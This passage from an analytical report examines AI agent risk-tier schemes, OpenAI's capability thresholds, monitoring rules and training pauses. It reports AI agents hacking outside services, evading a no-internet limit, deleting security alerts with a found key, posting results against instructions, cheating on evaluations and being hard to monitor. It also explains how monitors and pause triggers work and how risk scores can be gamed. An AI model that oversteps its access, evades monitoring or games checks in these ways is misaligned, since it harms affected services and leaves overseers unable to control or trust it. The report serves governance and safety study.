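The weights and boundaries mostly reflect their authors' judgement. Liu and colleagues derived their dimensions from existing governance frameworks and describe their scores as illustrations of typical deployments. They concede that different users may score the same agent differently. They used real incidents to write a list of 20 risk factors for coding assistants, but that list replaces a checklist that affects only the recommended controls, not the tier.

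The seventeen agents in *Recursive Governance* are invented. Narayanan and Nagaraj chose the cap of 20 for their simulation and say that a real institution should set it using operational data. Dayos's tiers are in use, but the published results report only that licence fees fell by $121,000 a year and that retiring the old system took 45 days. They don't show how often the agent made mistakes in each tier.

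None of these schemes includes a comparison of its tiers with real incidents. A fair test would score agents using only what people knew before each incident, and would also score similar agents that had caused no harm. The harmless agents are essential because a scheme that rates almost everything High would otherwise appear to predict almost every incident. The 695 incidents that Wang and colleagues collected could supply the harmful cases, but researchers would have to find the harmless agents separately.

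Adding scores also assumes that a step from 1 to 2 represents the same increase in risk on every dimension. In ARC, moving from stateless operation to session memory adds as much to the total as moving from potential harm to a single user to potential harm to a whole department. An organisation can reasonably use the total to decide which agents to look at first, but not to conclude that an agent with 28 points is twice as dangerous as one with 14.

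### How people lower a score

A small change in one answer can move an agent to a lighter tier. Suppose the email assistant sends replies without review, giving it an autonomy of 5, and has two tools, one for reading the company mailbox and one for sending mail. If its owner rates its impact as 5, the formula from Narayanan and Nagaraj gives a score of 17.2, in the middle tier. If the owner rates its impact as 4, the score is 14.2, in the lightest tier. Reasonable people could disagree about whether a bad reply to a customer deserves a 4 or a 5, so the owner could choose the lower rating without lying.

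ARC's payment agent example shows that a single score can change an agent's tier. Liu and colleagues describe agents that execute purchases and payments, yet they give the example a 1 for action authority, a score they reserve for systems that read or advise. Full authority to execute transactions scores 3. Correcting the score would move the agent from Medium to High, but under the average rule it would stay Low, with its average rising from 1.25 to 1.42.

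As a safeguard, Narayanan and Nagaraj require the chief risk officer, or a delegate, to countersign the impact score that the business owner assigns. This makes it harder for a manager who wants a quick launch to choose the lower score alone. But they state this requirement only for impact. The owner of the email assistant could keep the impact at 5 and claim that someone reviews its activity logs every day. That would lower its autonomy from 5 to 3 and its total from 17.2 to 11.2, which is again in the lightest tier.

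The reviewer should therefore also ask for evidence of oversight. IMDA recommends tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. If an owner claims that someone checks the agent every day but has no such records, the agent should get the higher autonomy score. As with the approval rates for Claude Code, a low rejection rate doesn't by itself prove that the person checking the agent is inattentive.

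Splitting an agent can lower its score too. Suppose the company replaces the email assistant with one agent that reads mail and another that sends whatever the first one writes. If their owners judge each agent in isolation and give both an impact of 3 and an autonomy of 5, the reading agent scores 9.2 and the sending agent 11.0. Both are in the lightest tier, although together they do the original assistant's work. ARC's rule that a group takes the highest tier of any member would leave the pair in the lightest tier.

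The company may have had a good reason to split the agent. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA recommends several agents with narrow roles over one "all-powerful" agent. Yet it also lists multiple interacting agents as a source of risk. These positions are compatible if the split limits what one agent can make another do. IMDA suggests that agents exchange structured requests instead of free text and that companies limit the memory that agents share. A sending agent that accepts only an order number and a delivery date is much harder to misuse than one that emails any text it receives. Scoring the pair more leniently would make sense only if the sending agent is restricted in this way.

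To contain failures, Narayanan and Nagaraj keep a map of which agents use the output of which others. When one agent fails its tests, the system blocks every agent that depends on it, directly or indirectly. In their simulation, one failure blocked six agents and left ten running. The same map could show whether the mail reader's output can reach the sender. But it contains only the connections that developers have declared, so it could miss a link between two agents that exchange information through a shared folder.

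### When someone adds a tool

A tier can become wrong after approval if a developer adds a tool. Liu and colleagues tell users to reassess an agent whenever its capabilities, tools or deployment context change. Stanford has a similar rule, and its high-risk systems also have an annual review. The owners of those systems must tell the data owner about material changes. A system owner who forgets to report a new tool, or considers it too minor, could leave the system in the wrong tier for months.

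IMDA recommends that organisations define which events trigger a change review, and lists tool modifications as an example. It suggests a lighter review for small prompt changes and a full governance review for a new model or greater autonomy, but doesn't specify which review a new tool should receive. A company could reasonably use a light review for another internal lookup tool and a full review for the first tool that can write to customers.

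Software can detect some changes without relying on the owner. Narayanan and Nagaraj propose scanning an agent's configuration whenever a developer saves a change to it, and on a regular schedule. The scan records the tools, model, instructions and declared connections needed to calculate the agent's tier. An agent can't run unless the inventory lists it as validated.

Narayanan and Nagaraj list a changed prompt or model version, but not a new tool, among the events that suspend an agent until it passes its tests again. If the log-searching agent gained the wire-transfer tool, the scan would find it, but the cap would leave the score unchanged. Recalculating the score automatically is therefore not enough. The scan should also suspend the agent when it finds the first tool that is irreversible or can send information outside, until someone has reviewed its impact.

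A configuration scan can miss a change made by a supplier. If a company has approved a connection to a calendar service and the service later adds a function for inviting outsiders, the company's configuration file may not change. Organisations can limit this risk by controlling connections. In IMDA's case studies, Tencent's coding agent asks users to confirm that they trust a new MCP server when they first connect to it. GovTech, which builds digital services for Singapore's government, banned MCP servers in the first phase of its coding assistant rollout, then began allowing approved ones, starting with the server for the design program Figma. Neither measure necessarily detects a new function on an approved server, so the company also needs to compare the server's current list of tools with the list it reviewed.

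An organisation also needs a rule for restoring an agent's autonomy after a problem. Huang proposes reducing autonomy automatically when monitoring detects a problem, such as a security agent's confidence falling below 85%. To restore it, the organisation must document the cause, improve the controls where needed, test the agent under the tighter limits, strengthen monitoring and get approval from the head of security. These conditions give the reviewer something definite to check, although someone still has to decide how much testing is enough.

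## Developers' rules that combine model capability with tool use

ARC and the formula from Narayanan and Nagaraj score an agent's tools, autonomy and likely impact, but not its model's capability. If a company replaces the model with a much stronger one and changes nothing else, the agent can keep the same score, even though it may now use the same tools in ways nobody had considered. Companies that build the most advanced models instead set thresholds for model capability, and some of their rules apply only when a capable model also has tools.

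### What High and Critical mean

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). It covers only severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected computer systems. It reaches the Critical threshold if it could create a new kind of threat.

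The High and Critical labels differ mainly in when OpenAI must have safeguards in place. A High model needs them before deployment, along with security controls during development. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it, because a model that can break into well-defended systems is already dangerous during testing.

OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests a model may have reached a threshold. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, then weighs the results with other evidence and can ask for deeper tests, such as trials by outside experts. The group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. This process differs greatly from checking the domain of an email address, because people can disagree about whether the same test results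 show that a model has reached the threshold.

In the framework, dated 15 April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, but it still linked to the 2025 version. OpenAI had promised a revision two weeks earlier, and late that month OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* mentioned a framework in progress for its new training practices.

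The delay mattered because the 2025 version contains no safeguards for Critical models. It requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until the company has specified some. In August, when OpenAI had determined only that Astra might be Critical, it wrote stricter security requirements, let the Astra training and evaluations that met them continue, and kept many others paused. Critics could object that development should have stopped completely until a full standard existed, and OpenAI could answer that the new requirements were the standard. The framework doesn't settle this because it lets the company decide when it has specified enough safeguards.

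### Tools inside a capability threshold

The definitions of the Critical capability threshold include what a model could do with tools. A model can be Critical in cybersecurity if a "tool-augmented" version can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems without human help. In biology, a model can qualify if it could produce a dangerous agent by itself once connected to tools and equipment. A model can meet either definition before anyone has connected it to tools. OpenAI accordingly described Astra as able to find and exploit such flaws "with the right tools and access".

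This closes a loophole in triggers based on access, which a company can avoid by removing a tool, such as an email assistant's sending function. Astra remains Critical even if it is disconnected from the internet. Removing tools can still count as a safeguard, because OpenAI accepts a model's lack of the output channels it would need to do harm as one argument that a deployment is safe.

Tools also affect how OpenAI tests a model and when it must test again. Evaluators are supposed to use the best available scaffolding, since a test without tools could understate what an attacker could do with the model. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capability. It must run a new evaluation when a significant new feature means the old one no longer reasonably applies. Giving an existing model its first way to contact outsiders could meet that condition, although someone has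 to judge whether the feature is significant.

### The monitoring rule of August 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out a monitoring rule that combines a capability level with a condition about tools. The rule's scope depends on the terms "reinforcement learning" and "inference". Reinforcement learning is training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. Inference is running a model to produce output, whether for a customer, an employee or a test.

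| Model | Reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools | Other inference with tools | Work without tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below GPT-5.6 Sol's level | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| At Sol's level or above, except Astra | Monitored | Not covered | Not covered |
| Astra | Monitored | Monitored | Not covered |

"Not covered" means only that this rule doesn't require monitoring. OpenAI was already monitoring its internal coding agents, for example. The trigger in the last row is precautionary. OpenAI added the monitoring requirement for all of Astra's inference with tools once it determined, on 7 August, that the model might be Critical.

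Monitoring begins with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token, a small unit of text. If they find something suspicious, they pass the case to automated investigators that use more computing power. These check the model's tool calls, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

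OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags concerning activity. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Pausing when in doubt is a better default than a coding agent's approval prompt, where a tired user can let an action through with one click.

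The times are targets, and they may run one after the other. If the alert takes the full 30 minutes and the teams take another 30, an agent could keep working for an hour after the first sign of trouble. OpenAI has since made the final step faster. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a central system introduced in November that authorises each research job before a model can generate output for it. After a decision to stop a job, its output ends within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, it denies every request. The system does not shorten the time needed to notice a problem or decide how to respond.

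OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference computing it monitors, though this varies widely between workloads. If the rule covered a hypothetical 30% of all inference, monitoring would add about 6% to the company's total inference computing, compared with about 20% if the rule covered everything. This gives OpenAI a financial reason to limit the rule to capable models with tools, apart from any judgement about which systems are most dangerous.

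The condition "Sol capability or higher" is inexact because it compares one model with another without specifying a test. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, estimated that tasks Sol could complete half the time would take a skilled human 71 hours. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 13 to 11,400 hours, partly because METR had discarded attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. OpenAI could place its next flagship above Sol without a precise measurement, but for a smaller model that matches Sol at programming and little else, the company would have to choose which comparison counts.

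OpenAI's wording covers Astra only when it is used "with tools", but The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that the new setup covered all inference with Astra. Under the article's wording, the rule would cover Astra correcting the grammar of a paragraph even if it used no tool to do so.

OpenAI later applied the rule more widely in practice. In its safety documentation for Astra, OpenAI extended monitoring for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developers intend, to all tool-using inference in the model's external deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November, monitoring of its frontier models covered all internal deployments that used tools. OpenAI had also decided to train frontier models without live internet access. Raj reports that, whatever the model's level, every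 research job with agentic inference now needs an approved safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the work is safe enough.

Monitoring may also become less informative as models improve. It depends on monitorability, or how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. For example, a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that leaves it out. OpenAI found that Astra, the model that triggers the most monitoring, was less monitorable than Sol. This is a reason not to treat the table's last row as a complete answer.

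### Why the same tool matters more in a stronger model

OpenAI had focused its earlier monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs because these could combine advanced capabilities with tools, sensitive systems and network access. The combination matters because a more capable model may be able to reach more than its permissions allow. Suppose two models have the same permission to run code in a sandbox with no network access. The weaker model can do only what the sandbox permits, but the stronger one may be able to reach the network if it can find an unknown flaw in the sandbox.

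OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which documents the tests of a coding model released in February, contains some evidence of this. In one test, Cyber Range, models attack simulated networks. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded at least once in 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. In one scenario, a model has to work out that a server is running a modified program, find a copy, discover its weakness and exploit it. GPT-5.3-Codex did this without the memory addresses that earlier models had needed from the testers.

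The model also used ordinary access in ways the testers had not planned. In one scenario, it was supposed to detect faulty encryption using a low-privilege account and a program for capturing network traffic. Instead, it captured messages from a logging service and decoded them to recover the password. In another, its attack set off too many alerts, so it searched the machine, found a key in a log and used the key to delete the alerts. A list of tools would not have distinguished this model from a weaker one that had the same tools but could do neither.

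These simulations had no active defenders, and real networks contain more distractions. The simulations still show that a tool's risk can change after the inventory is written. Clinton's incident-response agent is a milder example from ordinary work. After his team upgraded its model, the agent got a repair started by messaging another agent.

Less capable models can pose the greater risk with prompt injection. To steal a payroll file, an attacker needs only an assistant that follows a stranger's instructions, as GPT-4.1 often did in the RATION tests. A company that restricted tools only for its most capable models would leave the assistant most susceptible to these attacks unrestricted. A capability condition makes sense when the concern is what the model itself might work out how to do, but it is a poor substitute for limits on combinations of access.

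### Models that might have crossed a threshold

In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations, OpenAI reports that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, was the first system OpenAI deployed as High in biology. A model qualifies as High if it gives meaningful help to a novice trying to create a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could provide. The definition doesn't require tool use, but tools could contribute to that help. OpenAI describes evaluations that test whether a system can order materials over the internet as well as whether it can supply useful information.

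Later classifications suggest that a model can earn the High label without tools, through what it knows and can explain. OpenAI also treated GPT-5.3-Codex and other models in the GPT-5 series as High in biology. The biological tests for GPT-5.3-Codex consist of questions about laboratory work, such as finding the error in a protocol, and OpenAI ran one of them without web browsing so that the model could not look up the answers. ChatGPT agent's tools may have added to the concern, but a chatbot with the same knowledge could have met the same definition.

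GPT-5.3-Codex was also the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, and here the reasoning is easier to follow. From past attacks that caused severe harm, OpenAI identified three necessary skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently. It chose a test for each. In symbols, if T₁, T₂ and T₃ mean that a model passes the three tests, the reasoning is:

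High ⇒ T₁ and T₂ and T₃

A model that fails any of the three tests is not High, but passing all three doesn't prove that a model is High. OpenAI had put earlier models below High after they failed at least one test. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, so OpenAI could no longer rule out High and applied the safeguards.

Consecutive models could differ only slightly. On CVE-Bench, which tests consistency, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and its predecessor 87%, a difference of about three successes in 102 attempts (34 problems, three attempts each). Their Cyber Range results differed more. In outside testing by the security company Irregular, GPT-5.3-Codex solved 86% of the network attack challenges, up from 68% for its predecessor, but slightly fewer of the vulnerability challenges. It solved none in a set that required planning longer operations.

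On this evidence, caution was reasonable, because waiting for certainty might have meant waiting until a real attack occurred. OpenAI's safeguards also had drawbacks. A monitor screened requests and answers for dangerous cybersecurity content, but on a deliberately difficult set of examples, only 24.1% of the answers it flagged belonged in its target categories. Customers who often do high-risk security work had to verify their identity to keep full access, even though much of that work is defensive.

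Precautionary labels are also hard to remove. Every stronger model will probably pass the same three tests, so OpenAI will need harder tests, or a different kind of evidence, before it can rule out High again. OpenAI allows itself to relax safeguards in one situation, when another company has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection, even if OpenAI's own model is as dangerous as before. It must then rigorously confirm the facts, publicly acknowledge the change, judge that overall risk won't meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the other company.

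### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The High label led to a dispute over protection against misalignment, which OpenAI had not applied. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, contended that the framework required this protection before OpenAI used such a model widely inside the company, and that OpenAI had therefore broken its own published rules. A breach would matter legally because of SB 53, California's law on advanced AI.

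The disputed wording is in a table, where the safeguards column beside the definition of High in cybersecurity requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". That requirement doesn't mention autonomy, but the neighbouring column, which explains the risk, refers to models that could get around OpenAI's sandboxes or monitoring "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, sufficient for something like a cyberattack, without human direction.

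In a note in the system card, OpenAI conceded that its wording was ambiguous. It said the safeguards were meant to apply only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and promised to make this explicit in future versions. The two readings can be written as conditions, with H for High in cybersecurity, L for long-range autonomy and S for the duty to have the safeguards:

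- **The Midas Project:** H ⇒ S
- **OpenAI:** (H and L) ⇒ S

Read on its own, the safeguards column supports the Midas Project's position. The column expressly limits other duties, for instance by requiring protection against misuse only for external deployment, so OpenAI could have added a condition about autonomy but did not. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an independent commentary from April 2025, long before the dispute, similarly concluded that High capability in cybersecurity "probably" triggered misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment.

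OpenAI's reading fits the table's purpose better. The safeguards are meant to address the risks in the neighbouring column, which links the danger of a model escaping control to autonomy. If that danger can't arise without autonomy, a safeguard against it seems pointless for a model that has none.

A second table, on abilities that OpenAI is still researching, could support either side. Its entry for long-range autonomy calls for a safeguards report on misalignment "if a model has High or Critical capabilities" in any of the three main areas. Taken literally, this means a High label is enough to require the report. But the entry appears under the heading "potential response", so it may instead describe what OpenAI would do after finding long-range autonomy in a High model. The entry on undermining safeguards has the same condition and refers to "the discovered capability", which fits the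 second reading.

The framework suggests a middle position that neither condition captures. One argument OpenAI may use to show that a misaligned model won't cause severe harm is that the model can't carry out such tasks autonomously. Under this approach, OpenAI must still write a safeguards report and support that claim with evidence that the Safety Advisory Group can examine.

The evidence available in February would have made that report difficult to write. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust evaluations or thresholds for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. It also acknowledged that its after-the-fact monitoring of internal use would not have been adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. In the card, OpenAI also wrote that the Cyber Range results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

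OpenAI applied different standards of proof to the two parts of its condition. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that capability out, but treated long-range autonomy as absent because it didn't yet have evidence of it. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, the safeguards would have applied even under its own reading of the condition, unless it could show that the model lacked long-range autonomy.

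The definitions also overlap. A model can be High because it automates entire cyber operations against reasonably well-protected targets, which it probably could not do unless it could carry out a long attack undirected. The autonomy part of OpenAI's condition therefore matters mainly when a model is High for the other reason, that it automates the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. OpenAI could not rule out either kind of automation for GPT-5.3-Codex.

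The Midas Project therefore has the stronger case on the literal text, though not an overwhelming one. OpenAI's interpretation is a plausible account of what it intended, but a rule doesn't tightly bind a company that can explain after a release what the rule meant. OpenAI could have avoided the argument by adding "if the model also has long-range autonomy" to the safeguards column in 2025.

California has since sued OpenAI on broader grounds. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". According to ITPro, the complaint concerns those incidents and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. A court has yet to judge these allegations, and the complaint is not a finding by California on how to read the February wording.

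### Had an internal model already reached Critical?

The Hugging Face breach, in which agents running on OpenAI's models broke into a real company, raised a similar question about the higher threshold, Critical. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model is also Critical in cybersecurity if someone can tell it only the broad aim and it then plans and carries out a complete, novel attack on a hardened target. If the breach demonstrated that capability, OpenAI should have applied the rules for Critical models before it raised the possibility that Astra was one.

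Every adjective in the definition is open to dispute. The case that a model had crossed the threshold is that the breach was real, involved outside systems and was not assigned by anyone. Skeptics can question whether Hugging Face was a hardened target, whether the methods were novel or just well executed, and how much the agents' original task had guided them. A successful attack shows that a system was vulnerable to that attack, but not that the attacker could defeat well-protected systems in general.

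OpenAI listed the breach and the preliminary evidence about Astra as separate developments. The Next Web, citing Axios, reported that Astra was not involved in the breach, so if the breach did demonstrate Critical ability, an earlier model had it. OpenAI called Astra the first model it was "designating" at this level. The wording is careful, because the framework's controls start when the company designates a model, which may be some time after the ability appears.

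A few weeks before the breach, METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. Because its own measurements were so uncertain, METR relied on benchmark results that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. The judgement is of little use for assessing cybersecurity capability, since a model that cannot automate AI research may still be able to break into a well-protected network.

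According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported in July that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which was doing this work, but OpenAI said the team remained. Either way, the framework depends on people inside the company to notice when a threshold may have been crossed and say so while a launch is waiting. In November, OpenAI announced that METR and three other organisations would get deeper access to its models and systems, which should make it easier for outsiders to question such decisions.

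### Comparing thresholds between documents and companies

OpenAI has published two frameworks that treat tools and autonomy differently. When OpenAI (2026) released the Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May, it called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. But OpenAI designates the newer document as its framework under California's law.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
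|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident |
| Tools | Part of Critical in biology and cybersecurity | Part of Tier 3 in the same two areas |
| Autonomy | Long-range autonomy is a research category | Part of the tiers for loss of control, most of them still exploratory |
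| Safeguards | Listed beside each threshold | Chosen to suit the model and its deployment |

The last row is relevant to the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. Tier 2 for cyber offence in the newer framework closely follows the definition of High, but it has no accompanying list of safeguards. A critic making the Midas Project's argument about a later model would have to rely on OpenAI's general promise to reduce risk to acceptable levels, and it would be harder to show that the company had broken that promise.

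The newer framework's tiers for loss of control also combine abilities in a way that the older framework doesn't. A model reaches Tier 2 if it can do sustained work at about the level of a human expert and can also reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. Tier 3 also requires that the model can operate autonomously for long periods and outperform the best experts on most complex projects. An agent that can work on its own for days but can't reliably evade detection would not reach Tier 2, however many tools it had.

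Comparisons with other companies are harder. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that developers' policies share, including conditions for halting development and an intention to test models without underestimating their capabilities. OpenAI acknowledges that its paired reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's framework influenced which risks it tracks. METR cautions that each policy nevertheless reflects its own approach. For instance, a commitment to full testing means little unless the developer says which tools the model will have, because one company might allow web search and another a complete set of hacking programs.

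OpenAI's *pacing our model development* calls for changes to SB 53 that would require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation. Companies that have not voluntarily adopted something like the August rule would then have to do so and spend the computing power it requires.

In late 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed capability limits for the whole industry. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time its models were about to pass a limit. For the first limit, OpenAI suggests criteria focused on whether people can monitor the models. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

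OpenAI favours setting the limits by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, combined with other evaluations. A single number would be far easier to compare with a limit than "Sol capability or higher". But according to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect the gains that models get from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's values, because they come from its internal code. A model's perplexity is the same whether it runs in a sealed test environment or has access to a company's mail system and payment account, so a limit based on perplexity would still need a separate condition about tools.

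## Pauses after agents made unauthorised outside contact

Capability thresholds let a developer add controls before a model has done any damage. In 2026, several of the strictest limits on tool use came only after an agent had contacted an outside system without permission. Responding to an actual event avoids the need to predict what a model might do, but it depends on someone noticing the event. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian medical services portal. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI discovered this on 11 August, 54 days later, while reviewing its models' past activity.

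Few of these pauses followed a published rule that named the event beforehand. In September, OpenAI described a general commitment to respond, including by slowing or stopping work, whenever continuing would pose "an unacceptable safety risk", and gave its summer pause as an example. The commitment doesn't define which events count, so the company decided after each incident what to stop and the conditions for restarting.

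### The long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model took several unauthorised steps, including publishing a result on a public website despite instructions to share it only on Slack.

OpenAI paused internal access because its pre-deployment tests had missed such failures. Its existing controls also assessed actions one at a time, but a series of steps could be a problem even if each looked acceptable. The pause could prevent further posts but not undo the first one. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people working on the same public benchmark had already read it, and six later record entries cite it.

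The post doesn't mention any condition OpenAI had set in advance for lifting the pause. Before restoring limited access, the company wrote new tests based on the failures and trained the model to retain its instructions during long sessions. It also added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it and alert the user, who can let the work continue after a false alarm.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be low in severity, but it gives no figures. The model may not repeat the same action in a replay, so a replay without misbehaviour is weak evidence that the safeguards work.

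The severity judgements are also debatable. One miss classed as minor was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop. The command timed out and did no harm, but a reviewer deciding whether to give the model more access would probably care more about what the model had tried to do.

By 20 July, limited access had been back for several weeks, and OpenAI had observed no serious circumvention of the safeguards. It had also begun adjusting the monitor, which was deliberately conservative at first, to interrupt less often. This further de-escalation was gradual, and OpenAI named no threshold for it.

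### The July halt and the return of work

The July breach of Hugging Face led to a much wider restriction. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models also hacked four other services, which the company did not name. OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from producing output in any research-cluster run that "could execute code or use tools that could access the internet".

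Unauthorised outside contact by agents triggered the pause, but every run that could execute code had to stop, including runs that had never contacted anyone.

OpenAI restored a more limited and secure way to execute code "fairly quickly". It then checked whether each workload (a computing job such as a training run or an evaluation) could safely resume. Some restarted under the new controls, and others needed changes first. Over the following weeks, OpenAI developed requirements including stronger isolation for untrusted code and network controls designed to prevent one compromised workload from reaching the internet by itself.

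OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It used the time to strengthen and test its research environments and to expand monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer, while smaller runs tested the safeguards and provided more evidence that the models behaved as intended. The largest run restarted on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. OpenAI did not specify how much evidence would be enough.

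Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI had paused some Astra work. This pause had a different trigger from the others, because it followed from the model's test results. Each Astra workload could resume once it met the stricter security requirements, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first. This condition is easier to check than a call for more evidence of good behaviour, because somebody can compare the workload with a written list of requirements.

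### The September pause

On 20 September, an agent in a training run designed to have no live internet access sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. It later decided to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its "most capable models", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

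OpenAI said it paused the runs because its safety case had assumed that the model could not access the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The incident disproved the first assumption. If other runs relied on the same assumption, the argument that they were safe also failed, even if their agents had done nothing wrong. OpenAI called the incident "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones, so the damage alone doesn't explain such a wide pause.

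This comes closer than the other cases to a trigger set in advance, because the safety case already stated what had to be true. It also gives a reason to act on a minor incident, since a harmless question to a chatbot can disprove the assumption just as the theft of a database can.

Press accounts differ on what caused the pause. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) and Business Standard link it to the event of 20 September, while the Associated Press links it to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites. OpenAI's explanation supports the September account. The cause matters for deciding when to lift the pause, because repairing one training environment would not show that agents had stopped probing government sites.

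Reports also differ on the date. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* puts the incident on 2 September, probably a typo for 20 September. OpenAI said the pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, which fits a start on the later date.

### What "tool-use (defined broadly)" covered

OpenAI's statement of the pause doesn't define "tool-use" or name the "most capable models". It's also unclear whether "with tool-use" applies to training, evaluation and inference, or only to inference. If it applies only to inference, OpenAI also stopped training runs in which the model used no tools.

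The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a notice that OpenAI had "resumed reinforcement learning (RL) training and internal inference of our frontier models". This gives some idea of what had stopped, although the two statements don't match exactly.

| Activity | The pause as worded | The restart notice |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with tools | Covered | Resumed |
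| Training without tools | Unclear | Mentions only reinforcement learning |
| An employee's coding agent | Covered | Resumed, as "internal inference" |
| An employee's question that needs no tool | Not covered | Would count as "internal inference" |
| A customer's web search in ChatGPT | Covered if it used one of the "most capable models" | Not mentioned |

Customers could probably still use tools during the pause. The restart notice refers to "internal" inference, and none of these press accounts reports that customers lost access. OpenAI had already released Astra to customers, who would likely have noticed losing functions such as web search. But the pause statement contains no exception for customers, so this is an inference.

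Leaving customers out of the pause would be consistent with OpenAI's reason for it. Its safety case assumed that a training environment had no internet access, whereas a customer who asks for a live web search expects the model to have it. The incident therefore disproved nothing about the arrangements for customers. But it showed that a model might keep looking for outside help after its permitted tools had failed, which could matter in a customer's system too.

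The words "defined broadly" make more sense given the agent's permitted tools. OpenAI had given it a search tool and a stored copy of the web, with no intended live connection. A pause limited to "tools with internet access" might have exempted the run that caused the pause, because the agent officially had no such tool. The July wording would have covered that run because the agent could execute code, so OpenAI could have used a more precise phrase.

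OpenAI's condition for restarting included more red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to defeat a system's protections. The company used teams of AI agents for this, and an agent that tests a sandbox is using tools. If those agents all ran on the "most capable models", the pause as worded prohibited the red-teaming needed to end it. Either the pause had at least one exception, or some of the agents ran on other models. An explicit exception for supervised security tests would have avoided the problem.

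### The delay before the shutdown

The September training run continued for hours after the monitoring system detected the outside contact. According to Mediafax, the system detected the contact after about 15 minutes, and a human reviewer began examining the case three minutes later. Business Standard reports that the run was expected to stop automatically but did not, which caused confusion about whether anyone should stop it. Staff shut it down manually about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert.

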